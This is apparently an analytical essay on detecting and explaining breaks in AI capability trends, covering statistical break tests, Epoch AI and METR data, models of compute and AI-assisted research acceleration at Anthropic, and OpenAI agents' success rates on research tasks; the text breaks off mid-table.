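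A search for breaks can mislead if it tests only the dates of well-known events. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) looked for breaks in the relation between AI innovation and the public's response to it. For each month of 2022, it measured how much better two separate fits did than one. Four months contained well-known events, including the release of ChatGPT, and the other eight served as placebos. February, a placebo, scored highest, and the ChatGPT month ranked 11th out of 12. If the search had covered only the four event months, one of them would have ranked first and might have been mistaken for a turning point.

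Gradual change can also be mistaken for a break. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that when the true trend curves smoothly upwards, the sup-F test will almost certainly report a break once there is enough data. For example, fitting a separate line to each half of an exact quadratic curve, instead of one line to the whole curve, reduces the squared error by 15/16. The test correctly rejects the single straight line, but the trend doesn't change abruptly at any date. The difference matters for forecasting because growth continues at a new constant rate after a break but keeps speeding up on a smooth upward curve. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint and that real accelerations might be more continuous.

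A trend may also break more than once, and in 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to handle this. For each number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error, then tests whether one more break would improve the fit by more than chance would. The procedure suits long economic series, but scores from 17 models are too few to show much about a second break. With at least three models in each segment, there are 45 ways to place two breaks, and fitting three lines and two dates requires estimating eight constants.

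### Seventeen record-setting models

Instead of a significance test, forecasters often use an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each constant to a measure of the error. The two usual ones are

$$\text{AIC}=n\ln\frac{S}{n}+2k,\qquad \text{BIC}=n\ln\frac{S}{n}+k\ln n,$$

where $S$ is the sum of squared errors and $k$ the number of constants. The model with the lower value is better, and BIC penalises extra constants more heavily once there are eight or more observations.

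Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses AIC and BIC to compare a single line with a bent one, each fitted to the 17 models that set a new record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, requiring the two lines to meet there. The best date was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Adding the bend lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI then drew 2,000 new samples from the 17 models, with repeats allowed. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%.

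This is reasonable evidence against a constant slope, but it is weaker than it looks because the criteria count the break date as one ordinary parameter, and searching over 5,000 dates leaves more room to fit noise than one such parameter would. Epoch AI also didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve. The size of the change is uncertain too, since the 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

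The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the first reasoning models came out. That doesn't rule them out as the cause of the speed-up, because the fit doesn't allow a jump. In its later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other in September 2024, and if we extend both lines backwards, they meet in February 2024. If there was a jump in September followed by faster growth, a method that forces the lines to meet will put the bend months too early, so the April date doesn't have to correspond to any event.

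The small number of models limits all of these methods. Epoch AI's fit implies a scatter of roughly 3 points around the trend. With that scatter and 17 evenly spaced scores over four years, the slope has to change by about 8 points a year for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if the break is at a known date in the middle. Epoch AI found a change of 7 points a year. Finding no break is therefore only weak evidence that the slope is constant. A forecaster who does find one has reason to suspect that its estimated size is exaggerated, because with so little data a modest change reaches statistical significance mostly when noise has inflated the estimate.

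The errors also aren't independent. Successive records often come from the same laboratory and build on the same recipe, and a quirk in one benchmark affects the scores of many models. If the correlation between one error and the next is 0.5, then 17 scores contain about as much information on the trend as six independent ones. The usual thresholds are meant for independent errors, so they produce too many false breaks here.

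Keeping only record-setters adds a bias, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measured score happens to be too high. Releasing more models creates more chances for this to happen. If the models are equally good and measurement error is random, the best of ten scores will on average be about one standard deviation of that error higher than the best of two. More releases can therefore raise the measured frontier a little without any progress. This effect is probably too small to explain the 2024 acceleration, but it could easily shift its estimated date.

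### Predicting scores outside the fit

A forecaster mostly wants to know which curve predicts best, and one can test that directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared eight curves on four measures of capability:

| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a+bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group |
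| Piecewise line | One line, or one with a single break if BIC is lower | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Speeds up very slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Speeds up, depending on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

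The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. A straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially.

Epoch AI compared the curves using an expanding window. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added one model at a time to the fit, predicting again after each, until it reached the end of the data. It judged the curves mainly by their average error on models released within six months of the end of the fit. To check that the result didn't depend on the choice of record-setters, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with the main numbered releases of three laboratories and with two versions of a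 daily series, and reached the same broad conclusions.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up compared with a single line from 2023. The reasoning split predicted best across the three measures, with reasoning models starting higher than the others and improving two to three times as fast. However, several of the accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. To test how stable the ranking was, it left out one observation at a time (or a block of the daily series) and checked whether another curve then ranked first. This check is useful, but it doesn't give a p-value.

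The expanding window keeps future scores out of each fit, but the grouping of models still relies on hindsight. Epoch AI chose the split after reasoning models had succeeded, and nobody in mid-2024 could have fitted a line to a group of models that didn't exist yet. The result is therefore better evidence about how to describe the acceleration than about whether a forecaster could have predicted it. The three measures also aren't independent, because they cover many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

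On WeirdML, a single line predicted best and there was no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Lewis attributes the result to how the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Another possible explanation is that only about a year of WeirdML data comes from before the reasoning models, which is too little to show a change of slope reliably. WeirdML is therefore only weak evidence against a general acceleration.

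Later data fit a new constant rate better than growth that keeps speeding up. Epoch AI found that the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026 lie close to a straight line. A dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg, which includes models up to April 2026, shows the time horizon doubling about every 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's figure from January.

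### Two measures from one benchmark

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a sup-F test on a narrower ability, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, the tested model decides which experiments to run, and a second model, the same throughout, writes the code. A run may use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

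They scored the models in two ways. The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares only their final scores, regardless of computing time.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted their trends to 17 models that were at the frontier when they came out. Using the logarithm of each multiplier, they searched for a break at every release date with at least three models on either side. To find how large the biggest $F$ would be without a break, they generated 3,000 artificial series from the single line plus randomly drawn errors, and ran the same search on each.

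| Measure | Plotted against | Largest $F$ | p-value | Doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | Release date | 26.5 | under 0.001 | 14.0 months, then 3.0 |
| Compute multiplier | ECI score | 14.5 | 0.003 | 15.7 points, then 4.6 |
| Performance multiplier | Release date | 7.2 | 0.12 | 14.6 months throughout |

The largest $F$ occurred at GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in all three cases. It wasn't significant in the last case, so the team kept a single trend. If they had named GPT-5.2 in advance and used Chow's test, an $F$ of 7.2 would have given a p-value of about 0.008. The p-value was 0.12 instead because they allowed for the search and used the actual errors rather than assuming a normal distribution.

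The second row shows that a general speed-up in capability in December 2025 can't by itself explain the first. A speed-up alone would have broken the compute multiplier's trend against time but not against the ECI. The trend broke against both, so the same gain on the ECI now goes with a much larger gain in this particular skill. By the autumn of 2026, a forecaster using the old relation to estimate research skill from ECI scores would have produced estimates that were far too low.

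The measure without a statistically significant break may still have changed. Its p-value of 0.12, from 17 models, is compatible with a real but smaller change, and the peak at the same date is some evidence for one. The difference between the measures also depends partly on their units. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the best model tested, the performance multiplier rose 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose 8-fold. Near the expert's level, extra hours bring only small improvements, so a slightly better final score can correspond to a large saving in time. Both numbers are correct, and someone forecasting how much experimental computing AI will save needs the compute multiplier. But the drop from 14 months to 3 doesn't mean that the models' judgment suddenly began improving almost five times as fast.

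The evidence for a break is fairly robust. The break appeared in at least 91% of resampled datasets under every variation that Jaffe and Sherburn tried except dropping the two newest models, when it appeared in 82%. Its date is less certain. It fell exactly at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the samples and at GPT-5.4 in 20%. The earlier trend is the weakest part of the comparison, because only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2, and its doubling time could be anywhere from 6.6 to 54 months. As with the ECI, a smooth acceleration might also produce a large $F$.

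### One S-curve after another

A trend can also break downwards. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data are as consistent with an approaching plateau as with exponential growth. In February 2026 they fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025:

$$h(d)=\gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d+\delta_2).$$

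Here $d$ is the release date, $\sigma$ the S-shaped function used earlier for benchmark scores, and $\gamma$ the ceiling. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes is fastest, is 6 June 2025. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The record at the time was about an hour and a half, so the curve should level off at a little over three hours.

The S-curve fitted these horizons much better than METR's exponential, typically missing by about 5 minutes rather than 18. But Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes and squared, a 20% miss on a 160-minute horizon counts 1,600 times as much as a 20% miss on a 4-minute one, so the older models hardly affect the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

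Their main model is more interesting, because it explains how exponential growth could come from technologies that each run out:

$$h(d)=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\bigl[1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\bigr].$$

The S-curve $b$ represents the base model and $r$ represents reasoning, with $r$ equal to zero in models without reasoning. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning can sustain growth after the base model stops improving. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point, and then levels off. In this simplified version, the growth rate falls each time a component levels off, whereas METR's doubling times got shorter. The fitted equation can produce such a speed-up because the reasoning part starts contributing only when reasoning models appear.

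The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026, when both would have been at roughly six hours, and flattened after that. Half of the reasoning curve's rise was still to come, so the horizon could then at most about double, which would put the plateau at around 12 hours.

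Horizons have since grown faster than either curve. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the S-curve paper, was 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, is above the ceiling of the single S-curve. The reports of November 2026 put the best models at about a work week. METR had added new tasks by then, so the exact ratio means little, but a plateau near 12 hours is hard to reconcile with it. (Of the three forecasts at the start of this section, 37 hours is the closest to a work week.)

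For a while the ECI appeared to be levelling off on schedule. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model had set a new record when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September, by which time the trend line had reached 165. The score was still inside the 90% band for the next record, so a forecaster following the band would not have declared a break. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page with that model's results, later listed a best score of 173, above the 170 that the September trend gives for January 2027. The page also gives GPT-5.2 a score about two points higher than the September data did, so some of the gain may come from re-estimation. Even without those two points, the record would have risen by at least eight points since June.

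These results count against the dates that Ge and colleagues estimated, but much less against the general idea. Their paper presents the plateau as a plausible alternative that another breakthrough as large as reasoning would prevent. Anyone can explain continued growth afterwards by adding a third S-curve, so to test the idea, a forecaster has to say beforehand when the current curve will bend and what would count as the start of a new one. Ge and colleagues gave a date for the bend, which later data could contradict.

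## Finding out what caused a break: compute, algorithms or AI's own help with research

How long the new slope lasts after a break depends on what caused it. If capability rose faster because developers were buying chips faster, progress will slow when they can no longer afford to keep doing so. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the recent doubling of the time horizon every three and a half months, puts that limit at around 2030, after which further scaling would cost trillions of dollars. If the cause was a single better training method, scores would jump and then probably go back to rising at the old pace. If AI systems were doing part of the research, the new slope could last and even get steeper, because each better model would help to build the next.

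### A slope that credits compute with everything

Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points a year while the training compute of the best models grows fivefold. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{15}{\log_{10}5}\approx 21\ \text{points for every tenfold increase in compute.}$$

The division is correct, but a developer would gain fewer than 21 points from a training run ten times larger, because the slope also includes gains from better training recipes. Ho and colleagues attribute a little under half of the yearly gain to compute, so about 10 of the 21 points come from larger runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the slope implies a lower score for GPT-5, but GPT-5 scored higher.

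The table gives the yearly rise in the ECI under two assumptions. In the middle column, all progress depends on compute. In the right-hand column, recipes keep improving at their old rate whatever happens to compute.

| Growth of compute per year | All progress depends on compute | Recipes improve regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 15 points | 15 points |
| Twofold | 6.5 points | 11 points |
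| None | 0 points | 8 points |

As long as compute keeps growing fivefold, we can't tell from the trend which column is right. That depends on where better recipes come from, and developers find them largely by running experiments, which also use compute.

### Compute for experiments

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around this point. They write the time horizon $Y$ as a function of effective compute, which is training compute $C$ times an algorithmic multiplier $A$. If $A$ doubles, a model is as good as one trained with the old algorithms on twice the compute. Their two equations are

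$$Y=F(AC),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

$E$ is the compute used for experiments, $\lambda$ is how strongly progress responds to it, and $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If $E$ grows at a constant percentage rate, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$, because the numerator and denominator then grow equally fast. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this settling takes only months.

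If compute for training and for experiments both grow at rate $g$, then

$$\text{growth rate of }Y=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g,$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs and $\lambda/\beta$ is the indirect effect through better algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, as in the middle column of the table. The slope of 21 points greatly overstates the return to enlarging a single run, but on these assumptions it is about right for what happens when a developer slows down all of its computing.

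To fit the model, the team estimated how much compute OpenAI used for research and development from 2018 to 2025. They took OpenAI's spending from its tax filings and from Epoch AI, then converted dollars to FLOP, partly by guessing which chips OpenAI had used and how heavily. Compute and the time horizon both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. The data are enough to calculate the ratio between the two growth rates, but the claim that one caused the other comes from the model's equations. The same ratio could be calculated for anything else that grew steadily over those years, such as the number of researchers.

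If $\gamma$ is constant, the equations imply that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute among models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. The figure rose to 95% when they corrected for how efficiently each model's compute was split between model size and training text. The trend still levelled off slightly for the largest models, and the team doesn't consider the evidence decisive.

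The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute keeps growing at about the historical rate until 2028 and then slows. The 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches one month seven years later than on the simple trend. Distant milestones are delayed the most because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown.

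This is a good way to convert a forecast of spending into a forecast of capability, as long as researchers' labour isn't what limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues say that their main model includes neither human nor AI labour, so it rules out a self-sustaining speed-up from AI doing research. The time horizon has also grown faster since they fitted the model. For the model to explain a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, compute would have had to grow 1.75 times as fast (on a logarithmic scale), and outsiders don't have the data to check whether it did.

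### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR examined such data at Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether capabilities were improving faster and how much of any speed-up came from AI. It published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to the extracts from the assessment that Zvi quotes, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by type of work, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

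Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but it means readers outside Anthropic cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

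The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered the evidence Anthropic removed, and judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and it limits the claim to well-specified tasks.

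METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but steady growth only continues the trend at its old slope. Compute would have to grow faster than before to make the trend steeper, and METR found that its growth hadn't sped up.

If we apply Ho and colleagues' split to Anthropic, compute contributed about 0.45 of the old pace and better recipes the other 0.55. For overall progress to reach 1.9 times the old pace with the same contribution from compute, recipes have to contribute 1.45, which means improving more than two and a half times as fast as before. The true split at Anthropic may be different, but if compute's contribution stayed the same, whatever doubled overall progress must have more than doubled the part that doesn't come from compute.

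METR's finding is also hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which capability speeds up only when compute does. It doesn't refute the model, because METR's public statement is about training compute, and Anthropic could have increased its compute for experiments faster.

### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

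The first of these would be a problem for the estimate, which is the new pace divided by the old one. If Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 was a third higher than its scores suggest, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 with no change in the newer scores. METR gives an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. It also notes that the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, on which recent training has probably had the most effect.

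Some readers of the same scores think Claude Mythos was a single large jump, and that progress before and after it was no faster than usual. Zvi considers that a valid reading of Anthropic's public models, though he never believed it. With only a few models after the break, a one-time jump is hard to distinguish from a steeper slope, but only a steeper slope would put later models further and further above the old trend.

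Three unreleased models make a change of slope more likely than a single step. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. The most important points on the chart therefore belong to models that nobody outside the company can test.

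A forecaster who repeats this analysis should date all the models the same way. Suppose a developer usually releases a model three months after finishing it. If the forecaster uses release dates for the old models and completion dates for the new ones, fifteen months of progress will appear to have taken twelve, which raises the estimated slope by a quarter.

A changing mix of companies can also make growth appear to speed up. In May 2026, Benjamin Todd found that frontier developers' total revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. He explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the growth rate of the total was moving towards tenfold as Anthropic's share rose.

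An invented example with two companies shows how strong this effect is. One starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. A chart of the best model from any developer can show the same false acceleration when a developer that was already improving faster takes the lead. METR's figure of 1.9 avoids this problem because it compares Anthropic with its own past.

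### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Many news reports, including Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), give the figure of about 80%, usually without METR's warning that it is very uncertain. The figure is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If Anthropic used to improve its models at a pace of 1 and now does so at 2, AI's help accounts for 0.8 of the difference, and without it the pace would be 1.2. If AI's share is anywhere from a bare majority to nearly all, METR's range for the speed-up implies that AI could be adding as little as 15% to the old pace or as much as 200%.

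Part of the argument rules out other causes. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but would not explain why it has lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The argument is reasonable against any one of these causes, but several in succession could sustain the faster pace for a year. METR presumably examined that possibility with the internal data, and the removed evidence would matter most here.

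The rest of the public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's staff. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In May, it had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

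Even if the twelvefold gain were accurate, the pace of research could have increased by much less. Whitfill and colleagues mention a version of their model in which algorithmic progress depends on both experiments and labour. If we weight them equally and keep experiments fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour. To make recipes improve about 2.6 times as fast, AI would then have to make researchers about seven times as productive. The equal weights are only an illustration, and nobody knows the right ones.

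Code output is easier to measure than productivity. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR research note the following month, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code still implies that coding agents more than double an individual researcher's productivity. A simple formula shows roughly why. If writing code has a weight of one third in a researcher's work, eight times as much code multiplies their productivity by $8^{1/3}=2$. With a weight of one sixth, the result is only about 1.4.

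Better evidence would come from changing the amount of AI help while keeping everything else the same. A company could stop some of its teams from using its newest model for two months and compare their results with other teams' results. Randomised trials already do something similar for single tasks, but they don't show whether a whole laboratory makes faster progress. Public research contests can also help, since they keep a record of every improvement. METR has sorted the human and AI contributions to one of them, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

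The cause of a break also matters under Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the relevant threshold is met if capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible reason for the faster pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She concludes from the published version that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

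An estimate this close to a threshold of two can easily fall on either side of it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic conceded that the true figure could plausibly be above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

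Anthropic then announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says this model doesn't meet it. The two statements are compatible because the documentation is about a single model, while the announcement is about where the company expects its research to go. A forecaster learns more from the estimate and its interval than from whether Anthropic has declared the threshold met.

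### When better models speed up research

Suppose AI really is the main cause. Whether progress will then keep accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas run out compared with how much each improvement helps to find the next. Let $A$ again be the quality of algorithms and $R$ the total research effort, including AI's contribution:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}R,\qquad R=R_0A^{\varphi}.$$

$R_0$ is the effort that would exist without AI's help, and $\varphi$ measures how much better algorithms add to it. Putting the second equation into the first gives

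$$\text{growth rate of }A=R_0A^{\varphi-\beta}.$$

If $\varphi$ is smaller than $\beta$, ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, so progress slows unless the company keeps adding staff and compute for experiments. If the two are equal, progress continues at a constant percentage rate even when $R_0$ stops growing. If $\varphi$ is larger, progress keeps speeding up without further outside resources, which is what people usually mean by a self-sustaining acceleration. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss the economics behind it in a July 2026 note for METR.

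In practice, $R_0$ also grows, at a rate $n$. Without AI's help, algorithms improve at a long-run rate of $n/\beta$. With help that is too weak to sustain itself, the rate rises to $n/(\beta-\varphi)$ and stays there. At $\varphi=\beta/2$, algorithms therefore improve twice as fast as they would without AI's help, but there is no explosion.

The next table shows the pace of algorithmic progress over time, as a multiple of the starting pace, for different values of $\varphi$ with $\beta$ set to 1. At the start, algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, the estimate of Whitfill and colleagues, and AI begins to help.

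| $\varphi$ | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 12 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.0 | – | Infinite after 17 months |

The equation is no longer realistic where it gives an infinite value, because chips, electricity and the time experiments take would limit progress well before that. The earlier columns are more useful. Every row eventually reaches a pace of about two, so measuring a doubling once doesn't tell us which row we are in. At that point, the acceleration is nearly over in the first row but has hardly begun in the last two.

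I would therefore treat the most dramatic extrapolations from METR's result as conditional claims rather than forecasts. Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the acceleration compounding, and one year of scores with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether it does.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and some of the growth rates it examined had recently risen again. It isn't confident in that assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data. But according to Bot Mutiny's summary, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. In the extracts that Zvi quotes, METR also reports hearing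 that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous work.

That last point makes $\varphi$ uncertain. It could rise once AI can do the remaining work alone, or fall if progress comes to be limited by tasks that only people can do or by the wait for experiments to finish. A second measurement in late 2027, using the same index and baseline period, would help a great deal. If Anthropic is then still improving its models at about twice the old pace, the feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself. A pace of four or five times the old one, without faster growth in compute, would be much harder to reconcile with such weak feedback.

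## Going from benchmark scores to use, productivity and revenue

A higher benchmark score earns a developer money only if customers get more useful work out of the model. Researchers separately measure how often a model succeeds on real tasks, how much more people produce with it, how many firms use it and what they pay. All four have risen with the ECI, but at very different rates. In 2025 one leading developer's revenue grew about three times as much as another's, so even a perfect forecast of the ECI would have left a company's revenue very uncertain.

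### Success on OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's researchers now give much of their daily work to coding agents, which provides data on tasks that somebody needed done anyway. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026; update November 2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

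The rates vary greatly with the kind of work. The table below also includes figures from the update reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Type of work | Success without human help |
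|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

With differences this large, researchers can raise the average success rate just by changing what they delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks and never improves. If monitoring grows from 10% to 39% of its work, its overall success rate rises from 30% to 46%. OpenAI warns that such changes may have affected its figures. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI also updated its methodology for the comparison, so joining the September and November series would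 be a mistake.

The bias could also go the other way. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before. If the tasks within each time band also got harder, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. Monthly success rates for each type of work would resolve much of this uncertainty, because anyone could then average them with fixed weights.

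Some of the uncertainty comes from how OpenAI scores the tasks. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. For example, if it leaves out 20 of 100 tasks and counts 37 successes among the other 80, it gets a success rate of 46%, but the true rate for all 100 tasks could be from 37% to 57%. Leaving out uncertain cases distorts a trend little as long as their share and typical outcome stay the same.

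The unassisted success rate is also a narrow measure of usefulness. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so researchers finished more than twice as many of these tasks with agents as the agents finished alone. If a better model completes those same tasks without help, the unassisted rate can double while the number of finished tasks rises much less, although researchers save time.

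### How far real work lags behind the benchmarks

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses the data from OpenAI and a similar chart from Google to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% time horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Naam then estimates METR's horizon for models with the same ECI scores, using the rule that the horizon doubles with every five points. The estimates are 41 times as long as the real-world horizon at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI.

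Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which matters more for a forecast than the gap's size. If benchmark horizons double every four months and real-world horizons grow at the same rate, a 33-fold gap is a constant delay of about 20 months. If real-world horizons grow more slowly, the delay gets longer.

We can check this roughly by drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates, with 3 and 6 hours as the typical task lengths. For October, the log-odds of success are −0.16 at 3 hours and −0.62 at 6 hours. They fall by 0.46 when the task length doubles, so the curve crosses 50% at

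$$3\times 2^{-0.16/0.46}\approx 2.4\ \text{hours.}$$

The same calculation for March and for 80% success gives:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
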